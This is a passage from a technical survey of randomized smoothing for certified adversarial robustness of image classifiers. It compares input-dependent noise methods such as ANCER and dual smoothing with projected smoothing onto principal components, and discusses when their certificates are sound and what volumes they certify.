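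A half-space has infinite volume wherever its boundary lies, so volume can't distinguish a half-space whose boundary is close to the input from one whose boundary is far away. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* also certifies regions that are unbounded in some directions, and makes their volumes finite by counting only the part inside a cube. For images, the natural choice is the cube that contains all valid pixel values. The measured volume depends on the cube as well as the certificate, so a comparison is fair only if every method uses the same cube.

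## Choosing the noise separately for each input

Input-dependent noise can help because some inputs tolerate far more noise than others. However, it violates the smoothing theorem's assumption that the noise stays the same when the input changes. Researchers have proposed several fixes, each with a drawback, and they disagree about whether a fix is needed.

### Why the best noise differs between inputs

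With isotropic noise, the certified radius is R(σ) = σΦ⁻¹(p(σ)), where p(σ) is the probability of the top class. Raising σ increases the first factor but usually reduces the second.

If the decision boundary is flat and lies 1 unit away, then p(σ) = Φ(1/σ) and the two effects cancel, so the radius is 1 for every σ. Estimating p from samples makes the radius depend on σ. With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the radius at σ = 0.12 is only 0.46, because it can't exceed 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5 it is typically 0.99. At σ = 10 it falls to about 0.88, because p is then so close to one half that a small error in estimating it changes the radius a lot.

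Curved boundaries make a bigger difference. Suppose an input's class occupies an interval that extends 1 unit to either side of it. Even with exact probabilities, the certified radius is 0.96 at σ = 0.25 and 0.48 at σ = 1. Above σ = 1.48, more than half of the noisy copies leave the interval, and the smoothed classifier no longer assigns the input to its class. By contrast, more noise can only help an input whose class surrounds the others.

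Smoothing with a single σ can reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite earlier measurements in which raising σ from 0.12 to 1 cut accuracy on images of cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at the higher σ. A proposed explanation is that cats tend to lie in enclosed regions, which shrink under smoothing, while ships tend to lie in open regions, which grow.

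### One noise level per input

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, keep the network fixed and search for the σ that maximises the radius at each input. They write the noise as σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. The distribution of z doesn't depend on σ, so the gradient of the estimated radius with respect to σ is easy to compute. Each step of the search draws a few noisy copies of the input (often just one), averages the network's class probabilities over them, and moves σ in the direction that increases the radius.

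During the search, their code limits the estimated probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98. Without this limit, a network that is almost certain of its answer would appear to have an enormous radius at a tiny σ. The limit caps the estimated radius at 2.05σ, so the search raises σ until the top class starts to lose votes.

The final certificate uses 100,000 fresh copies at the chosen σ, so the search doesn't weaken its statistical confidence. The search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

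Alfarra and colleagues took networks trained on noisy images, as in the work of Cohen and colleagues, and chose σ separately for each test image. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. When they also chose σ separately for each image during training, it reached 50.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on ImageNet. Part of the gain may come from how they selected the results, because for each radius they report the best number of search steps as well as the best network, and fixed noise has no search steps to tune.

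### A separate variance for each feature

ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, extends the search to the noise in every feature. Let θᵢ be the standard deviation in feature i, so that the semi-axes of the certified ellipsoid are θᵢr(θ), with r(θ) = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). ANCER maximises the proxy radius while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the best isotropic ball:

minᵢ θᵢ × r(θ) ≥ R_iso,

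where R_iso is the best radius that the search over a single σ found.

The search starts from the best single σ and takes 100 steps, each using 100 noisy copies of the input. It solves a relaxed version of the problem, so the final ellipsoid can still leave out part of the isotropic ball. For the 1-norm, ANCER optimises the widths of the uniform noise in the same way.

The next two tables give certified accuracy in percent by 2-norm radius. For ANCER, this is the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a reward for large radii to the training loss.

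CIFAR-10:

| Training | Noise | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Fixed | 86 | 71 | 51 | 27 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| | One σ per input | 82 | 76 | 62 | 39 | 24 | 14 | 8 |
| | ANCER | 86 | 85 | 77 | 53 | 31 | 17 | 10 |
| SmoothAdv | Fixed | 82 | 72 | 55 | 32 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| | One σ per input | 82 | 75 | 63 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| | ANCER | 83 | 81 | 73 | 48 | 30 | 17 | 8 |
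| MACER | Fixed | 87 | 76 | 59 | 37 | 24 | 14 | 9 |
| | One σ per input | 88 | 80 | 66 | 40 | 17 | 9 | 6 |
| | ANCER | 84 | 80 | 67 | 34 | 15 | 11 | 9 |

ImageNet:

| Training | Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Fixed | 70 | 56 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| | One σ per input | 71 | 59 | 46 | 36 | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| | ANCER | 70 | 70 | 62 | 61 | 42 | 36 | 29 |
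| SmoothAdv | Fixed | 65 | 59 | 44 | 38 | 26 | 20 | 18 |
| | One σ per input | 66 | 62 | 53 | 41 | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| | ANCER | 66 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 44 | 37 | 32 |

Each figure is the best over several networks trained with different noise levels, so a row doesn't necessarily describe one classifier.

The gains are large for two of the training methods. For networks trained on noisy images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 rises from 51% with fixed noise to 62% with one σ per input and 77% with ANCER. With MACER, the advantage disappears at larger radii. At radius 1.5, fixed noise certifies 24% of the images and ANCER certifies 15%.

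Maximising volume enlarges the ball by a surprising amount. One possible reason is that ANCER searches for longer, running the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each input after the isotropic search has finished. Alfarra and colleagues found that their results kept improving with more steps, so the isotropic search had probably not reached the best σ. Giving the isotropic search the same extra computation would show how much of the gain comes from unequal noise.

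Comparing the proxy radius with the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid shows how much larger the ellipsoid is than that ball. For the networks trained on noisy images, the average radius of the ball is 1.45 on CIFAR-10 and the average proxy radius is 1.77. On ImageNet, the two averages are 1.81 and 1.98.

For the 1-norm, almost all the benefit of unequal noise on ImageNet is a larger certified volume. ANCER certified 48% of images at radius 1.0, against 46% with one noise width per input, but it raised the average proxy radius from 0.73 to 1.51.

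The searches add little time. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.6 seconds with fixed noise, 1.8 with one σ per input and 2.7 with ANCER. For an ImageNet image, the times were 110, 136 and 147 seconds.

### How the certificate can fail

A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when the noise depends on the input. The base classifier returns class B between 0.5 and 5 and class A everywhere else. For each input, the system uses noise with σ = 0.25 or σ = 4, whichever gives the larger certified radius.

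| Input | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 4 | What the system returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, radius 0.50 | A, radius 1.60 | A, radius 1.60 |
| 1.5 | B, radius 1.00 | A, radius 0.93 | B, radius 1.00 |

At 0, the system reports that the prediction is A for every input less than 1.60 away. But at 1.5 it predicts B. The prediction changes at about 1.45, where the system switches from one noise level to the other.

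The conflict arises because the smoothing theorem assumes a fixed σ, and the system uses different values at 0 and 1.5. With either value fixed, there is no conflict. A classifier that always used σ = 4 would return A at both inputs, as its certificate at 0 requires, and one that always used σ = 0.25 would have non-overlapping certified regions at 0 and 1.5. Sampling error isn't the cause, because all the probabilities in the example are exact.

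### Remembering past certificates

Alfarra and colleagues recognised this problem and added a memory to their method. The system stores every input it has certified, along with the prediction and the certified region. When a new input arrives, it computes a prediction and region as before and compares them with the stored ones:

- If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different prediction, the system returns the stored prediction. It also shrinks the new region until it fits inside the stored one.
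- If the new input lies outside that region but the two regions overlap, the system keeps the new prediction and shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.
- If the predictions agree, it stores the new result unchanged.

Regions with different predictions therefore never overlap, and no later answer can contradict an earlier certificate.

The class and radius returned for an input now depend on which inputs came before it. In the example, if 0 comes first, the system stores A with radius 1.60. When 1.5 then arrives, the system overrides B and returns A with radius 0.10. If 1.5 comes first, the system returns B with radius 1.00, and the radius at 0 then shrinks to 0.50.

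This also weakens a certificate's guarantee against attacks. Suppose an attacker moves an input from 1.5 to 0 before a newly started system sees it. The system returns A with radius 1.60, which covers the original input, but without the attack it would have returned B. With memory, a certificate guarantees only that the system's answers are consistent with one another from the first query on, so an attack before that query may have changed the answer.

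Súkeník and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier method that stores regions in a similar way, and they apply it to the memory used by Alfarra and colleagues as well. An attacker who controls the order of the inputs can influence the stored regions. Restarting the system also cancels its certificates, so a face-recognition camera guarding a building would have to keep the same memory for as long as it is in use. Eiras and colleagues, who use the same kind of memory for ellipsoids, recommend clearing it whenever the model is updated, which cancels every certificate issued before the update.

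The memory grows with every input, and a simple implementation compares each new input with every stored one. Ellipsoids make these comparisons slower. Eiras and colleagues suggest search trees to speed them up, but think ANCER is best suited to offline use, where response time matters little.

In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping regions with different predictions, so the memory changed nothing and the order of the inputs didn't matter. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps and abstained in those cases. These results suggest that the memory rarely affects ordinary test images, which lie much farther apart than the certified radii. They provide little evidence about attacked inputs, because an attacker deliberately places inputs inside certified regions.

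The memory also makes the reported radii harder to interpret. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that it could make any radius valid, even one unrelated to smoothing, because the system enforces the radius by overriding later predictions. They argue that very large radii would ruin accuracy by forcing the same class on many later inputs. That is true once the regions reach other images, but somewhat larger radii would not have lowered accuracy on test sets where no regions overlap. Certified accuracy on such test sets is therefore weak evidence that the radii are well chosen. The better argument for the smoothing radius is that the system should seldom need to override its own predictions within it.

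### Noise that varies slowly

Another approach lets σ vary from input to input, but slowly enough that a certificate can account for the change. Súkeník and colleagues worked out how slowly σ must vary.

When the noise level at the original input, σ₀, equals the noise level at the perturbed input, σ₁, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the worst classifier returns the wrong class inside a ball. If σ₁ is larger, it returns the wrong class outside a ball.

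Such a ball can make the certificate fail even when the input doesn't move. Suppose p = 0.999 and the wrong class fills a ball around the input that contains the shortest 0.1% of the noise. In d dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise is close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d) of that length. For a CIFAR-10 image, this fraction is 1.3%. Reducing σ by 5% therefore shortens the noise by about four standard deviations, which puts most of it inside the ball and changes the prediction.

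Súkeník and colleagues prove that for σ₁ < σ₀, knowing only p, no certificate can cover the perturbed input if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p)/d)).

A slightly sharper version of this condition gives the following minimum values of σ₁/σ₀:

| Data | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

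To certify a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999, σ can therefore fall by at most 4.7% anywhere within that distance. The real limit is stricter, because the table doesn't account for the movement of the input itself. A similar limit applies when σ increases. Images with more pixels are farther apart, which leaves more room for σ to change between them, but they also need a larger σ. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the permissible relative difference in σ between two typical images still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

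The limit is for the worst base classifier with a given p. A real network may keep its prediction under a larger change in σ, but knowing p alone isn't enough to prove it.

One method for choosing σ separately for each input obtains valid certificates by requiring that ln σ change by at most r per unit of distance. At distance R from the input, σ must lie between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR), and checking these two extremes is enough. The certified radius is the largest R at which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same for both. This radius cannot exceed the one that fixed noise would give for the same σ₀ and p, so any benefit has to come from a better σ₀.

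The noise level σ grows with the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that isolated inputs lie farther from the decision boundary. With a growth rate of r = 0.01, two images whose average distances differ by 5 receive noise levels that differ by only 5%.

The results are correspondingly modest. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method certified somewhat more than fixed noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but generally did worse at 0.5. The gains came mainly from images given a larger σ, which raised the sampling cap. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy differences between classes hardly changed. The calculations were too numerically unstable for ImageNet. The method showed clear gains on a two-dimensional toy problem, but σ could vary much faster there and the distance rule suited the data.

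### Noise that provably stays constant nearby

If σ doesn't change at all within the certified region, the limit on its variation no longer matters. Sun and colleagues build their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, on this observation. Suppose that σ is constant within a distance R_σ of the input x, and that ordinary smoothing with this σ gives a radius R_c. The prediction then stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

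min(R_σ, R_c).

For any such perturbation, the system uses the same σ as at x, so it returns the same class as a classifier that uses this σ everywhere. That classifier can't change its prediction within R_c. This argument works with any proof of the fixed-noise certificate. The system avoids the limit of Súkeník and colleagues because σ is constant across these perturbations, though Sun and colleagues credit their use of a Lipschitz argument.

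The remaining step is to prove that σ is constant near the input. Sun and colleagues restrict σ to a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so that a second network, the estimator, can choose it by classification. They smooth the estimator with its own fixed noise, and its standard certificate then gives R_σ. They set this noise at least as high as the largest value on the list so that the estimator's sampling cap doesn't limit the final radius.

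Each of the two certificates may fail with probability at most α/2. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most α, even if the failures are related. Splitting α this way barely reduces the radius. With σ = 1, 100,000 noisy copies and a vote share of 99%, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

In the one-dimensional example, σ switches from 4 to 0.25 at a distance of 1.45 from 0. No valid R_σ for that rule can exceed 1.45, so the false radius of 1.60 can't occur.

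#### Training and results

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first compute the certified radius of each training image for every σ on the list. They then train it to select a σ that gives a large radius, with little penalty if that radius is close to the largest. Another loss term trains the estimator to select the same σ for different noisy copies of an image, which increases R_σ. Finally, they fine-tune the classifier on the noise levels that the estimator selects.

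The paper compares its method with Multiscale, an earlier method that tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that yields a certificate. The tables give certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. The fixed-noise classifiers use the same pretrained networks without fine-tuning.

CIFAR-10:

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
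| Fixed, σ = 0.25 | 87 | 57 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73 | 49 | 38 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 48 | 32 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Multiscale | 77 | 39 | 28 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Dual smoothing | 71 | 45 | 34 | 18 | 9 | 3 |

ImageNet:

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74 | 64 | 52 | 35 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56 | 48 | 37 | 29 | 24 |
| Multiscale | 75 | 56 | 41 | 31 | 25 |
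| Dual smoothing | 74 | 61 | 48 | 34 | 17 |

Sun and colleagues highlight relative gains over Multiscale. On CIFAR-10, these are 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, or about 6 percentage points each. On ImageNet, they are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 3 to 7 percentage points.

Fixed noise with σ = 0.5 still leads on CIFAR-10 at every radius in the table up to 1.25, and on ImageNet it is at least as good as dual smoothing up to 1.5. It drops to zero beyond that because 10,000 copies can't certify a radius of more than about 1.6 with this σ. With dual smoothing, a single classifier gives some protection at large radii without the heavy loss of accuracy that comes with fixed noise at σ = 1.0. Someone who only needs protection up to radius 1 would do better with fixed noise.

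A longer list of noise levels can reduce certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10, adding 0.75 to the list without fine-tuning lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41% to 35%. With more values to choose from, the estimator probably makes more mistakes, and its own certified radii are probably smaller.

Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1, an increase of 60%. Preparing the training data for the ImageNet estimator took far more compute, about 5,400 GPU-hours. But the method needs no memory, and its certificates don't depend on earlier inputs.

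### Noise fixed at the clean input

Hong and colleagues argue that UCAN, whose generator network computes a separate noise pattern for each image, needs none of these repairs. They say the noise depends only on the clean input x and stays the same for every perturbation of x, and they prove that the prediction is then constant throughout the certified region. By contrast, they describe the noise in ANCER and RANCER as changing with the perturbation, and they present the memory in those methods as a drawback that UCAN avoids.

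The theorem is correct, but it applies to a classifier with fixed noise, not the one a user would run. Let g_x be the classifier smoothed with the noise chosen at x. The theorem states that g_x(x + δ) = g_x(x) for every δ in the certified region. After an attack, the system receives only x + δ, so it computes its noise from that input and returns g_{x+δ}(x + δ). The theorem doesn't guarantee that this prediction equals g_x(x).

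Hong and colleagues' prediction algorithm for UCAN works this way. It takes an input, runs the generator on it and then samples the noise. In the one-dimensional example, keeping σ fixed at 4 would give A at 1.5, as the certificate at 0 requires. But a system that receives 1.5 and has no record of the input 0 would use σ = 0.25 and return B.

The contrast with ANCER doesn't hold either. ANCER's optimiser also chooses noise for a single input, and its certificate is also valid as long as that noise stays fixed. If treating the noise as fixed in the analysis were enough, ANCER wouldn't need a memory. Eiras and colleagues write that the classifier for each choice of noise is robust, but the overall system isn't necessarily so.

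The objection also affects the published accuracies. UCAN's certified accuracy of 77% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 was measured using a separate classifier g_x for each test image, so it is not the certified accuracy of any single deployed classifier. Using one of these classifiers for all images would be sound, but its accuracy would have to be measured again, and noise tailored to one image may work poorly for others.

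Freezing the noise is legitimate if the system sees a trusted copy of the input first and can recognise later versions of it. A factory might photograph a part under controlled conditions, store the noise pattern, and reuse it for every later photograph of that part. This brings back a form of memory, because the system must keep the noise and reliably identify the part. An attacker who can pass off one part as another would defeat this scheme.

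Dual smoothing suggests a way to keep unequal noise without a memory. The generator could choose from a short list of noise patterns instead of computing thousands of values, and a smoothed estimator could certify that choice. The certified region would be the overlap of the estimator's region and the classifier's ellipsoid. If the estimator used isotropic noise, its ball-shaped region would cut off the ellipsoid's longest axes. The estimator would therefore need unequal noise too, with a fixed shape that suits all the patterns on the list.

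## Projecting inputs onto a few principal components

If a classifier deletes a direction from every input, changes in that direction can't affect its output, however large they are. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi) uses this to certify regions that are unlimited in most directions. The method deletes the principal components along which the training images vary least and applies randomized smoothing to what remains. It treats every input the same way, so it avoids the soundness problem of input-dependent noise.

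### The classifier and its certified region

Let U be a matrix with d rows and k columns. Its columns are the first k principal components of a random sample of training images, each scaled to length 1. The classifier handles an image x in four steps:

1. Project. Compute z = Uᵀx, the image's coordinates along the k components. This drops everything else in the image.
2. Add noise. Draw isotropic Gaussian noise in k dimensions and add it to z.
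3. Reconstruct. Multiply the noisy z by U, which gives an image of the original size.
4. Classify. Run the base classifier on the reconstructed image.

For CIFAR-10, k is 450 and d is 3,072. The reconstructed images differ slightly from the originals, so the base classifier gets some extra training on the reconstructions.

Steps 2 to 4, repeated many times, are ordinary randomized smoothing in k dimensions. The usual theorem therefore gives a radius R such that the prediction stays the same if z moves by at most R. A perturbation δ of the image moves z by Uᵀδ, so the certified region is

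{δ : ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R}.

Any δ splits into a part along the kept components, which has length ‖Uᵀδ‖₂, and a part along the discarded ones, which Uᵀ maps to zero. Only the first part is limited, so the region is a k-dimensional ball of radius R extended infinitely along the d − k discarded directions. In three dimensions, this is an infinite cylinder if k = 2 and the space between two parallel planes if k = 1.

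The brightness of the two neighbouring pixels varies mostly along the rising diagonal, so the projection keeps only that component, z. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) then changes z by (δ₁ + δ₂)/√2. If the certified radius for z is R = 0.5, the certified region contains (3, −3), which leaves z unchanged, but not (0.4, 0.4), which changes z by 0.57.

Projecting a perturbation can't make it longer, so the region contains the full d-dimensional ball of radius R. Along a unit vector u, the region extends R/‖Uᵀu‖₂. For a random direction, that distance is typically about √(d/k) × R, or 2.6R for CIFAR-10.

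#### Why the certificate is sound

The certificate holds for the deployed classifier and does not require any memory, because U and the noise level are the same for every input, including one that an attacker has changed.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, contrast a fixed projection with a filter that discards some noisy copies. A projection transforms the noise around x and x + δ in the same way, so the Gaussian guarantee carries over. A filter may reject a different share of the copies at each point, so the vote shares among the remaining copies can be misleading. In their one-dimensional example, the filter keeps only copies that the classifier labels with more than 90% confidence. Applying the usual formula to the votes of these copies gives a radius of 0.19 at an input only 0.1 from the decision boundary.

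#### Larger balls from the same idea

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues had already smoothed a classifier inside a subspace of principal components in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020), but they certified only balls. They showed that adding noise inside the subspace is equivalent to adding it in every direction and then projecting, so their method is ordinary smoothing of a base classifier whose first layer is a projection.

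The projection layer shortens the noise from about σ√d to about σ√k, which Awasthi and colleagues used to train with a larger σ. Among their CIFAR-10 classifiers with a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0, ordinary accuracy was about 65% with the projection and about 50% without it. The projection did worse at very small radii. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi found about the same R as with ordinary smoothing, so their gain comes from the discarded directions.

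The projection can also help against a max-norm adversary. Ordinary smoothing guarantees a max-norm radius of only R/√d. If a perturbation changes each pixel value by at most ε, its length after the projection is at most cε, where c depends on the subspace and lies between √k and √d. With k = 450, the max-norm radius could thus be up to 2.6 times as large. Computing c exactly is NP-hard, but Awasthi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for an upper bound on c, which is enough for a valid certificate.

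In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) project inputs onto sparse principal components, each of which uses only a few features, before applying a linear classifier. If the columns of U are the components and a is the vector of weights on the projected input z, the classifier's weights on the original features are Ua, and the usual dual-norm formula gives its exact radius. They argue that sparsity increases both the max-norm and the 2-norm radius. The max-norm claim is plausible, because a vector of length 1 with few nonzero entries has a small 1-norm. The 2-norm claim doesn't follow from their bound, which uses the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector. That factor is already as small as it can be when the components have length 1 and are orthogonal.

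### Attacks in low-variance directions

Unlimited protection in the discarded directions would add little if ordinary networks were already safe there. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi tested whether they were by attacking networks without a projection. The attack could use only low-variance components, those remaining after the leading ones had accounted for 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10 or 95% in SVHN. It followed the gradient of the loss like a standard attack. After each step, it adjusted the perturbation to use only these components, change no pixel value by more than ε and produce a valid image.

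The restricted attack succeeded about as often as a standard attack with an ε roughly a quarter as large. It succeeded far more often than random noise of the same size. Even at ε = 32/255, a person could still easily tell what the images showed.

For CIFAR-10, the first 620 components account for 99% of the variance, so the attacker could still use the remaining 2,452 directions. By the √(d/m) formula of Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker confined to a random subspace of that size would need a perturbation only about 12% longer in the 2-norm. The low-variance directions therefore seem to be safer than random ones, though the 12% and the factor of four are measured in different norms. The true factor may also be smaller than four, because the restricted attack took only 5 steps, each of them slow, while the standard attack took 40.

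A network can thus be vulnerable in a direction even if the data vary little along it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) give one reason in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, which considers networks whose training data lie exactly in a subspace. Training changes a unit's weights only along directions that occur in the data. Outside the subspace, the weights keep their random starting values, so the network still responds to changes there. Melamed et al. prove that, under certain conditions, a small perturbation perpendicular to the subspace flips the prediction, and that the same perturbation works for many inputs. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights make the network more robust.

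Real images vary at least a little in these directions, so training affects the weights there, but slowly. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), this leaves the network with small margins. For instance, size separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird can be smaller than a large insect. To tell those two apart, a classifier needs a feature that varies little, such as the presence of a beak. The network learns such features last, and training often stops before the margin is wide.

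Smoothed classifiers remain vulnerable to perturbations along the components that the projection keeps, too. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi attacked smoothed classifiers with and without the projection on 500 CIFAR-10 images. One attack perturbed only the low-variance components, and another could also add a perturbation with a 2-norm of up to 1.0 along the high-variance ones. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

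| ε | Low-variance only, ordinary smoothing | Low-variance only, projected | With high-variance part, ordinary smoothing | With high-variance part, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 76% | 79% | 34% | 35% |
| 16/255 | 71% | 79% | 28% | 35% |
| 32/255 | 59% | 79% | 20% | 35% |

With the projection, accuracy doesn't depend on ε, as the theory predicts. But ordinary smoothing already resists small low-variance attacks almost as well, and even with the projection, accuracy falls from 79% to 35% when the attacker also uses the kept components. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the top principal components contribute very little to adversarial perturbations, while the middle ones individually contribute the most. A projection that keeps several hundred components may well keep some of the middle ones.

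### Volume inside the cube of valid images

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi measure the region's volume inside the cube of valid images, which has side 1 and its centre at zero. They prove that this volume is at least

[π^(k/2) / Γ(k/2 + 1)] × R^k × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−k),

provided that R + t is at most 1/2. The function Γ extends the factorial, so Γ(k/2 + 1) is (k/2)! when k is even.

The first two factors give the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius R. The last factor is a lower bound on the volume of the slice of the cube reachable from x by moving only in the discarded directions. The ball and the slice are at right angles, so their volumes multiply.

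The bound on the slice relies on Jeffrey Vaaler's 1979 theorem that any flat slice through the centre of a cube of side 1 has a volume of at least 1. The slice through x usually misses the centre, and t is the max-norm distance between the slice and the centre. A smaller cube of side 1 − 2t, centred on the slice's closest point to the large cube's centre, fits inside the large cube. The slice passes through the middle of this smaller cube, so a scaled-down version of Vaaler's theorem applies. Reducing the smaller cube's side by another 2R leaves room for the ball, which can move each pixel value by up to R.

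The factorial explains why the bound is so much larger than the volume of an ordinary ball. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵, because the formula divides by 1,536 factorial. In 450 dimensions, it divides by only 225 factorial, and the volume is about 10⁻³²¹. The slice factor also shrinks as d grows, but more slowly, at an exponential rate.

#### Measured volumes

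The table gives the accuracy of each smoothed classifier and its median certified volume over correctly classified images, as a power of ten. The last two rows are for smoothing methods that certify balls in other norms.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
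| ANCER | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |
| Max-norm balls | 85.4% | 10⁻⁶¹⁰² | 92.6% | 10⁻⁶¹⁷¹ |
| 1-norm balls | 83.8% | 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³ | 93.0% | 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³ |

The gains over ANCER are 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 on SVHN, or factors of about 1.7 and 6.3 per dimension. The comparison favors ANCER, because ANCER ran without the memory that its certificates need. The gain is larger on SVHN because its images are easier to compress, so 150 components were enough.

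The factor of 1.7 is an average over directions in which the region's reach differs greatly. The region reaches about as far as an ordinary ball in the 450 kept directions and extends to the edge of the cube in the other 2,622.

The reported volumes also depend surprisingly little on R. As R grows, the bound rises to a maximum at R = k(1 − 2t)/(2d) and then falls. If the certified radius is larger, the method uses this value instead, which is still valid. For CIFAR-10 with t = 0.4, which Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi describe as typical, the maximum is at R = 0.015. Certified radii of 0.02 and 1 therefore both give a bound of about 10⁻³¹⁶⁰, close to the reported median. The true volume grows with the radius, but the reported figure depends mostly on the number of discarded directions and the image's position in the cube.

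Volume matters only alongside accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was similar for all values of k from 300 upwards. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi suggest keeping enough components to account for 95% to 99% of the variance. The proof holds for any set of perpendicular directions, but certificates using 1,500 random directions were generally worse than those using 450 principal components.

Finding t requires solving a linear program, which took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. For ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, the program didn't fit in memory, so the larger gains expected there remain untested. The linear program is needed only for the volume. Checking whether the region contains a particular perturbation δ only requires computing ‖Uᵀδ‖₂.

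### Lost detail and curved data

Principal components are chosen for how much the pixels vary, which may have little to do with what the image shows. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, trained networks on projected images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy was 45% with the top components, which accounted for 90% of the variance, and 55% with only the bottom components, which accounted for 20%. The top components did better on images without backgrounds.

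Projected smoothing loses only about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, partly because it keeps more of the variance. The smoothing noise probably also hides much of the fine detail, so removing that detail does little further harm. The loss could be greater on larger and more varied photographs.

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split each image into two smaller images and smooth each one separately, which reduces the dimension without discarding components. Their method certifies an ordinary ball, so it doesn't give unlimited protection in any direction. It is unrelated to Sun and colleagues' similarly named method.

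A single projection also works well only if all the images lie near the same flat subspace. One variable, the angle, is enough to describe points on a circle, but a projection needs two components to capture them all. Real images may have a similar structure. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used distances between neighbouring images to estimate how many variables describe a dataset. The estimates were 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, far fewer than the 450 components that the projection keeps, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

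These estimates may be much too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later work found that this kind of method severely underestimates dimension. A newer method gives 66 dimensions for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, while Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 for the whole dataset. Melamed and colleagues needed 153 principal components to account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, so it is unclear how many dimensions a curved description would save. As a compromise, Niazi and colleagues fit separate components around each input, but they certify only changes within the components they keep.

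### Changes that should alter the prediction

The certificate covers every change in the discarded directions, including changes that ought to alter the prediction. Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a cat and replaces its discarded components with those of a dog. Because z stays the same, the classifier returns the same class. The dog's components are faint at their natural strength, and a person would still see a cat. But the certificate sets no limit on their strength, so the attacker can amplify them until pixel values leave the valid range, without changing the prediction.

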